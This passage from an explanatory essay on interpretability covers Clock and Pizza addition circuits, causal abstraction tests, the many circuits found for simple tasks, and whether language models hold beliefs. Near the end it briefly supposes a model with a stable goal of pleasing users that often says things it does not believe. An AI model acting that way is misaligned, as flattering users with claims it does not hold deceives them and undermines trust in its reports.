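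Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. Among the circular networks, those with stronger attention were more likely to use the Clock, while those with wider layers were more likely to use the Pizza. One very wide network with ordinary attention met Zhong and colleagues' definition of a Pizza.

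### Same answers, different scores

Someone who sees only the chosen answers can't tell the two networks apart, since both get every sum right. Their scores differ, because the Pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In Pylyshyn's terms, the networks are therefore weakly equivalent if behaviour means the chosen answers, but not if it means the scores. The two parity machines were a harder case, because no one could tell them apart from any record of their outputs.

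Scores give the most detailed record of a network's behaviour, but the useful information is in their pattern rather than their exact values. Two Clock networks with different random starts can learn different frequencies, and their scores then differ too. If any difference in scores counted as a difference in behaviour, hardly any two trained networks would behave alike.

Even the pattern can mislead. Yip and colleagues compared the complete scores of a network with constant attention to both formulas, and the Clock formula fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weak second signal. Most units also respond a little at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

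$$-\cos(w(a-b)) \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, $-\cos(w(a-b))$ equals 1, so this term favours the right answer exactly where the main Pizza score is 0. A network can therefore produce scores like a Clock's by adding a correction to the Pizza computation.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention follow one template. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a result about remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both.

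Since 59 is prime, nothing divides it in this way, but circles with different frequencies can have a similar effect. Suppose the right answer is 20. On the circle with $k = 17$, the numbers 13 and 27 are next to 20, and by the Clock formula they score 0.99, almost as much as 20 itself. On the circle with $k = 3$ they score −0.62. Adding the scores from the Pizza network's three frequencies gives 3 for 20 and only 0.56 for 13 and 27. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and the network picks the candidate with the highest total score.

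The template predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds up the Clock scores of $m$ random frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, five circles are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine are enough for one a hundred times as large. In trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

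Some of the unity comes from the template's breadth. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit whose response follows a regular wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The template still excludes a lookup table. It also calls for only a few frequencies, whereas networks with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers use nearly every available frequency, about half the modulus in number.

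None of this contradicts Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry it out. They place the template at Marr's computational level, but it seems to belong at the algorithmic level, because it describes how the networks find the sum, and everyone already agreed on what they compute.

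### A disc in both networks

A later paper by much the same team goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that the Clock and Pizza networks have different circuits at all. They start from the finding that the input to a unit in the first layer after attention is close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, each with its own shift, or phase. If the two phases are equal, the input to the unit is

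$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The brackets are twice the coordinates of the halfway point between $a$ and $b$. The units that share this frequency together encode only that halfway point, regardless of their number or phases. When plotted for all 3,481 sums, the halfway points fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm.

If the two phases instead vary independently, the units encode the positions of both numbers separately. This takes four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. According to the theorem, these are the only two possibilities for such units. The Clock's circle of added angles is ruled out because $\cos(w(a+b))$ cannot be written as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$.

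Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and looked for these shapes. In both networks, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variance within a group of units with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them, needed four coordinates, and its points formed a torus.

They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. If a unit's phases are equal, the two numbers in that pair are equal. They compared the distributions of these pairs across the kinds of network, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.03 between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, and between 0.17 and 0.20 between either kind and the networks that form a torus. Counting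 the holes in each shape, which distinguishes discs, circles and tori, gave similar results in networks with up to three layers.

### Whether the Clock reading was mistaken

Contrary to the original account, the Clock networks tested have probably not yet added the angles when information leaves the attention part. If they had, pairs of nearly opposite numbers should be spread around a circle according to their sums, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found them bunched near the centre of a disc. McCracken and colleagues had also replaced the first-layer units of Clocks and Pizzas with fitted waves, and under many training settings the networks still got every sum right.

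Two networks that add alike don't necessarily work the same way. When Zhong and colleagues left each network a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two numbers being added. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. If the Clock network worked only from halfway points, it should also have had trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

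Attention might explain this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer units in networks with ordinary attention carry a second signal that depends on the sum $a + b$, as angle addition would produce. They consider the effect weak. But a signal that accounts for less than 1% of the variance can still determine the answer when the main signal is close to zero. Removing the second signal from the Clock network and then testing nearly opposite pairs would show whether this happens.

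Their other measurements also show a difference. On gradient symmetricity, the distance between networks with constant and ordinary attention was 0.78, while the same kind of distance was 0.03 for the phases. The values of individual networks overlap, so this measure can't always be used to identify which kind a network is, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds are nearly the same. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study by other researchers of how a transformer multiplies on a clock face, still cites the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms for one task.

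### Whether sameness depends on the level

Researchers could agree on all of these measurements and still disagree about whether the networks compute alike. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the network with the torus as an instance of the same general solution, since flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. But this flattening loses information, because the disc puts both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 (modulo 12) at its centre, while the torus keeps them apart. If any flattening were enough to make two solutions the same, a single point would count as the same solution too, since a torus can also be flattened to a point.

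They also suggest that all these networks split the same overall map, from a pair of positions to the position of the sum, into different intermediate steps. That is true of any networks that put the numbers on circles and add correctly. Most people would call two procedures different algorithms if they start and finish in the same place but take different steps in between.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) makes precise how the answer depends on the level of description. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If an explanation lists every detail of a network's computation, only that network implements it, so no two different networks share a mechanism. If it specifies only the function and allows any way of matching it to the network's parts, every network that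 computes the function shares it. The question is only interesting between these extremes, where the answer depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

The test for a shared mechanism works even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and close to 0 if they are clearly different.

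Sun and Toneva tested it on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 networks for each program. Pairs of networks with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. So two sorting programs can share the description "sort, then check" but differ in their individual steps.

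The researcher still has to choose the level, because the parts they choose to alter determine which differences the test ignores. Once they have chosen it, whether two networks match at that level is a fact about the networks that experiments can establish, so the verdict isn't arbitrary.

The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract template is enough to estimate how many circles a network will need for a modulus of 1,000. Predicting which sums will go wrong when someone removes a circle also requires knowing whether the network, like the Pizza algorithm, does badly on pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on a circle.

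## Whether internal access settles the mechanism

The researchers who disagreed about the Clock and the Pizza could read and change every number in both networks. Even with full internal access, researchers still have to show that a network runs one algorithm and not another. The standard test is to make matching changes to the network and the algorithm, then check whether they still give the same answer. This can rule out wrong explanations, but on some networks many different explanations pass the test.

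### One interchange by hand

The main example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) comes from a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of symbols. The answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree.

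If the symbols are 0 and 1, a tiny network can solve the puzzle. The following one simplifies a network that Geiger and colleagues describe. For the pairs $a, b$ and $c, d$, it computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c)$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2)$$

An output of 0 means yes and 1 means no. To align the algorithm with the network, we map "the first pair matches" to $h_1 = h_2$ and "the second pair matches" to $h_3 = h_4$.

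An interchange intervention runs the network on a main input but gives some of its units the values they had on another input, the donor. For example, the main input could be 1, 1, 0, 1 and the donor 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Donor | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Main input with the donor's $h_1, h_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

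In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first result from "matches" to "doesn't match". The second pair doesn't match either, so the algorithm now outputs "yes", as the network does. Neither input alone would have produced that output, so this is a harder test than comparing outputs without a swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

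$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_n;\, h \leftarrow h(x'_n)) = A(x_n;\, v \leftarrow v(x'_n)) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's, $x_n$ is the main input, $x'_n$ is the donor, and $h$ is the group of units matched with the algorithm's variable $v$. With 16 main inputs and 16 donors, there are 256 possible swaps of the first pair's result. The network and the algorithm give the same answer on all of them, so the IIA is 1. If $h_1$ alone were matched with that result, they would give the same answer on 168 of the 256 swaps, or 66%, because $h_1$ stays at 0 when the pair is 0, 1.

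IIA estimates how close a network and an algorithm come to an exact relation, causal abstraction. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in an agreed set, where $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables at the end. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also correspond to some state of the network. Large networks allow far too many swaps to try them all, so researchers test a sample.

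### Many explanations of a six-unit network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this rule out all but one explanation. They trained very small networks on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units, few enough to examine every possible circuit.

In one search, they first ran each part of the network with everything else removed and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the unit's activations and the descriptions of the units feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions each, for a total of 45,543.

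In another search, Méloux and colleagues started from the algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and they counted 56 such formulas simple enough for the network. They tested two and, after excluding redundant versions of the same match, found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's units with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms had perfect matches, and the same algorithm could be located in more than one place in the network.

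Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of described circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one described circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

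The counts make the disagreement look worse than it is. A circuit that works both with and without some connection counts as two circuits. XOR also has only four basic inputs, though the team added some noise to them, so a description has few cases to match. And a network with parallel routes could compute "A or B" in one place and "A without B" in another, in which case both algorithms would describe part of it.

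Still, the two formulas have different intermediate steps, and a perfect IIA isn't enough to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues argue against preferring the smallest circuit, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, selecting for simplicity also left more than one candidate.

### A mapping for every algorithm

In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own units, but trained networks tend to spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the matching puzzle in which researchers could find no grouping of units that fitted the two-step algorithm. They found a good match after rotating the space of activations, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because it is reversible. But countless more complicated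 mappings also lose no information, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't exclude them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test cannot distinguish between algorithms for a task if researchers may use any reversible mapping within each layer. Any such algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions.

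1. It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
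5. The network does the task correctly on every input.

The proof constructs the mapping one layer at a time, re-describing each layer so that any single coordinate identifies the state of the whole layer. This is possible because the layer has only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from any coordinate, because a label that identifies the input also determines what the algorithm would compute from it.

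Interchanges mix labels from different inputs. Suppose a layer has three coordinates and input number 5 gives (5, 5, 5). Swapping in the first coordinate from input number 9 gives (9, 5, 5), which no single input produces. Sutter and colleagues are therefore free to choose which activations this combination stands for. They work out what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose activations that lead the network to the same output. The third condition ensures that such activations exist, and there are enough to give every mixed combination its own.

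A mapping built this way is much like Block's lookup table, with a reply prepared for every swap. It also needs unlimited precision, which no real computer has, but Sutter and colleagues got similar results in practice when they trained complicated mappings.

They used small reversible networks as mappings and tested them on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, before any training. On the matching puzzle, the best mapping for an untrained network scored over 80%.

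The theorem doesn't predict these scores, because an untrained model can't do the task and so doesn't meet the fifth condition. If anything, the scores are more worrying than the theorem. A random network's activations still encode the names, and the mapping evidently had enough layers to learn what to pass to the rest of the network. A high IIA could therefore reflect what the mapping had learned rather than anything the model did.

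### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for ordinary objects. He argued that, on a simple view of what computing is, even a rock implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states). Suppose the two-state parity machine reads 111 and passes through the states even, odd, even, odd. A rock is always changing slightly, so at four successive moments it is in four different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If "even" means "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "odd" means "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock has passed through the machine's states in the same order.

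The usual reply is that this mapping covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the input had contained a 0. On the philosopher David Chalmers's stricter view, an object implements a computation only if separate parts of the object correspond to separate parts of the computation and affect one another in the right way.

Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind, because the network does have separate parts under the mapping and responds correctly to every interchange. The theorem is narrower in another respect, because it requires a network that already gives the right answers, whereas Putnam's rock doesn't have to do anything. Nobody could therefore use it to show that a network that adds is really multiplying. Only the choice of steps between question and answer becomes arbitrary. As with Newman's objection to structural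 realism, a match is informative only if something limits which matches count.

### Restricting the mapping

The most common limit is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations. This is reasonable because later parts of the network can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear mappings to locate variables in tasks from arithmetic to grammar, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable non-linearly.

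Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, an arrangement researchers compare to the layers of an onion. A search limited to linear mappings could miss such a variable. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that researchers may miss part of the mechanism if they use only linear mappings, but can find any algorithm in any network if they allow unrestricted ones.

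In their experiments on a network trained on the matching puzzle, linear mappings found the results for each pair more easily in the first two layers than in the third. This difference vanished with more powerful mappings, so it may not show where the network keeps those results. On the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most complicated mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. The linear score therefore seems to reflect the model more closely. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something to the score.

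Anyone who prefers simpler mappings, linear or not, has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers argued for years about the same trade-off for probes and never settled it.

Another approach is to look at what an experimenter must do to intervene. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching puzzle that computes whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four symbols in one step. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but one can infer this from the other two results, since a matching first pair and a final yes imply a matching second pair. Under a mapping that uses this inference, the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit. But to change "the first pair matches", the experimenter must also replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its final answer, which seems closer to adding the algorithm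 to the circuit than to finding it there.

Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementation in a minimal sense, because the experimenter can control the circuit in the ways the algorithm implies. They prefer a stricter standard for which implementations explain anything.

None of these limits would make much difference for the six-unit XOR network, because the mappings Méloux and colleagues used were already about as simple as possible. They matched each variable directly to units, with some activations standing for 0 and others for 1.

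### Testing an explanation on new cases

An explanation fitted to one set of inputs should also work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. The mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result of such a test depends a good deal on which new cases are chosen.

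The small network for the matching puzzle has the same weakness. Suppose a third symbol, 2, is allowed. Neither (2, 0) nor (1, 0) is a matching pair, so the two-step algorithm returns yes. But $h_1$ is now 2 and $h_3$ is 1, so the network outputs 1, which means no. It has been comparing the size of the difference in each pair. With only 0s and 1s, nobody could have distinguished this from checking whether each pair matches, even with an IIA of 1 and every weight known.

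Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of test the most important, because people rarely want to explain only the cases they have already seen. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They overstate another result when they claim that reversible networks couldn't learn the strange mappings that Sutter's theorem guarantees, which would make those mappings less of a threat. Sutter and colleagues report such a failure for one algorithm, which copies the first symbol and does everything else in a single step, and they attribute it to the limited size of their mapping. For the algorithms that compare pairs, the mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer.

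One can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network may not care which of two equally reliable explanations to use. This is reasonable as long as the explanations give the same results in the cases that matter to the engineer. For example, asking whether two inputs differ is equivalent to asking how far apart they are when both are 0 or 1, but the two questions can give different answers when an input is 2.

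### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Some of the non-uniqueness comes from the methods researchers use to find circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a simple copying task. The prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The team made four versions of the task, ranging from rarer to more common words, and a control that mixed them.

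An automatic procedure called ACDC found the circuits. It goes through the connections between attention heads and MLPs one by one and replaces what each connection carries with what it would carry on a scrambled prompt. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC drops the connection. Running it three times for each model and version gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two runs on the same version of the task shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for runs on different versions. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and in the larger models the circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger, so one might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

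Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections that appeared in all five versions and adding those found in only one. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own version, but the added ones helped with the other versions 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model. In the four larger models, connections shared by most versions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

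The same methods can detect a real difference. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and checked that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in both their connections and what they could do.

The transfer test alone shows less than the title suggests, because two quite different copying mechanisms could each work for both rare and common words and so pass the test. The shared connections are better evidence for a single mechanism, as are further experiments in which activations from different versions were interchangeable. But the circuits are defined by connections between whole components, so the experiments could have missed differences between features inside a component.

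The way researchers test a circuit can make it look complete when the connections the search selected would not perform the task alone. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Comparing explanations across models

Sun and Toneva also applied their test for a shared mechanism to language models, which had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each model, they made ten variants by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit for this task. They compared the models' activations on 200 sentences.

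The GPT-2 and Pythia models formed two groups. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the groups and 0.13 between them, where 1 means two models are indistinguishable by this method. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, someone who wants to know how the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters does this task could study the one with 160 million instead. A couple of pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't say why.

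They also prove a limit on how far apart two explanations can be. In simplified form,

$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \epsilon$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the two models' activations, and $\epsilon$ collects errors, including any difference between the models' outputs. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the networks that implement each explanation can vary. For a vague explanation $\kappa$ is large, so similar activations reveal little about whether the explanations agree.

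The method still has some of the earlier problems. It requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and repeated searches can return quite different circuits. It also compares two sets of activations by how well a linear mapping turns one into the other, so it again assumes linearity.

### What remains open with full access

Internal access settles some questions that behaviour can't, such as which of the two parity machines a box contains. But the candidate mechanisms that remain are different descriptions of the same numbers, and the usual interventions may not distinguish them.

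Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that researchers state exactly which explanations their evidence fails to distinguish. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that this change affects refusals on the prompts tested. It does not show that those activations are the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist under a new kind of attack. Which explanations remain depends on what tests experimenters can run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

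Removing a circuit is one such further experiment. A circuit that can do a task alone may have a backup elsewhere, so its success doesn't show that the network needs it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 circuits in turn, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and stayed below half a percent in the rest. The circuits from the largest model therefore can't be independent backups for one another, even though any two of them share less than half of their combined connections. Someone who only wanted to stop the model from copying could remove any circuit the search returned, but the model would also lose anything else those connections do. Someone who wanted to work out the steps of the copying algorithm would do better to start with the connections that recur across circuits.

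## Attributing beliefs and goals to a model

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a goal, so they also disagree about what would count as finding one in an AI model. Researchers who search for a copying circuit, by contrast, agree on what copying is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine the two main views of what it takes to have beliefs and goals.

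According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. A chatbot believes that 36 + 59 is 95 if something inside it represents that fact and guides its behaviour as beliefs do. A goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers the system towards it. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and goals if they best explain its behaviour across many situations. Its goals are the outcomes its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, is an interpretationist.

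In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) illustrates what an internal state adds to a description of behaviour with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network's answers may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat", but perhaps only one of these rules describes what causes the answers.

### From radical interpretation to thought logging

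In 1973, Donald Davidson gave interpretationists a method he called radical interpretation. The interpreter works out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. The interpreter has to work these out together, because different combinations can explain the same behaviour. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

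David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger, including what happens in his brain. Lewis admitted that nobody could know all this in real life. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we nearly can for a neural network, because its weights, activations and inputs are all available. The interpreter may also need some facts about the network's environment.

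Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. It describes a system in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot or wanting it to be hot. A list of active features is not enough to identify these attitudes. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition the model was representing, it could be something the model believes, wants or is only supposing.

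The long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Current methods supply only fragments of such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a standard probe has to be trained separately for each proposition. Feng and colleagues got further by combining probes for names and countries with a probe that detects which name goes with which country. They could then read off "Greg lives in Italy". So far, these methods reveal little about a system's goals.

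Chalmers discusses an experiment that shows a model's "belief" can be partial. Researchers edited the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Edited models also give related answers, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect after a change of belief. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

### Four conditions for a belief

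In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

| Condition | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right where we would expect the model to know | The model tags easy sums no better than chance |
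| Coherence | The tags fit together | It tags both "36 + 59 is 95" and "36 + 59 is not 95" as true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the tags works across subjects | A method that works for cities fails for sums |
| Use | The tags guide what the model outputs | Removing them changes nothing |

Although people have plenty of false beliefs, accuracy is required here because researchers look for such a state partly to explain why the model gets so much right. A state unrelated to the truth couldn't explain that. Researchers can check accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, which limits the method.

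Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with sceptics who say that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs because prediction is all it does. They argue that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth along the way.

### How probes for truth have fared

Researchers train truth probes on a model's activations for statements they know to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell reported success with this method in 2023. Millière and Buckner (2026) recount in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negations of their training statements, and the probes did worse than chance. The probes may have learned to detect something like "a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

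A probe that had learned nothing useful should have been right about half the time, but a later finding suggests how a probe could do worse. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models represent truth along two directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Suppose a model represents four statements with the invented numbers below. Suppose also that a probe trained only on affirmative statements adds the first number to twice the second and classifies a statement as true if the total is positive.

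| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Probe's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 | true |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −2 | −5 | false |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −2 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 | true |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. A probe that used only the general direction would get all four right, but the researchers could not have known to prefer it from the affirmative statements alone.

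Marks and Tegmark's later results are also more encouraging. They found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a direction that carries over between datasets, and that changing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, accept this as evidence of accuracy and uniformity. It is less clear whether models meet the use condition, because a large enough change to the activations might alter an answer even if the model seldom relies on that direction without intervention.

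It is also hard to show that a probe has found truth and not something that usually goes with it. Friedman and Duede suggest that it might instead have found "widely believed by experts". Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, but to separate it from expert opinion, they would have to know where the experts are wrong.

Degrees of belief are even harder to attribute. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's objections to the three usual ways of measuring them. A model's stated confidence varies from one run to the next. The consistency of its repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. Output probabilities apply to words, and it is unclear how to derive confidence in a claim from them.

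### The case for putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede think that these methods are too fragile for judging whether a model is trustworthy or working out how to steer it. They argue that a probe examines one candidate state in isolation, whereas a state is a belief or an intention because of how it works across many situations. They conclude that researchers should start by observing what models do in varied contexts, and look inside them only to test hypotheses based on this behaviour.

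Their precedent comes from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and researchers had mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication, and that prey produce signals covering just a small part of the body. When they applied these localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

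For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. An experimenter can vary the model's training and instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Geng and colleagues varied the last of these. They asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue or read about it. Afterwards, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. This matters for deploying a model in long conversations, whether or not the model has beliefs.

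Goldstein and Levinstein draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that we have far less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. Herrmann and Levinstein explain part of the difference. Experimenters can find out how confident a person is by offering payment. If someone announces confidence $x$ in a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, they can expect to earn most by announcing their real confidence. There is no reason to think a language model cares about money. However, experimenters can replay a prompt and change any activation as the model processes it.

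The claim about behaviour is weaker than it was. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models do not plan for the long term, but Goldstein and Levinstein now describe coding agents that divide a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans. The claim about access still holds, although researchers who can read every number in a model cannot tell from that alone which numbers amount to a belief.

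Goldstein and Levinstein also see a problem for both approaches. Small changes of wording can greatly change what a model does, and a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another hardly seems to be a belief. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. In the second case, the model would often say things it does not believe. Transcripts alone could easily fit either reply, which is a good reason to look for evidence inside the model.

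### Believing and accepting

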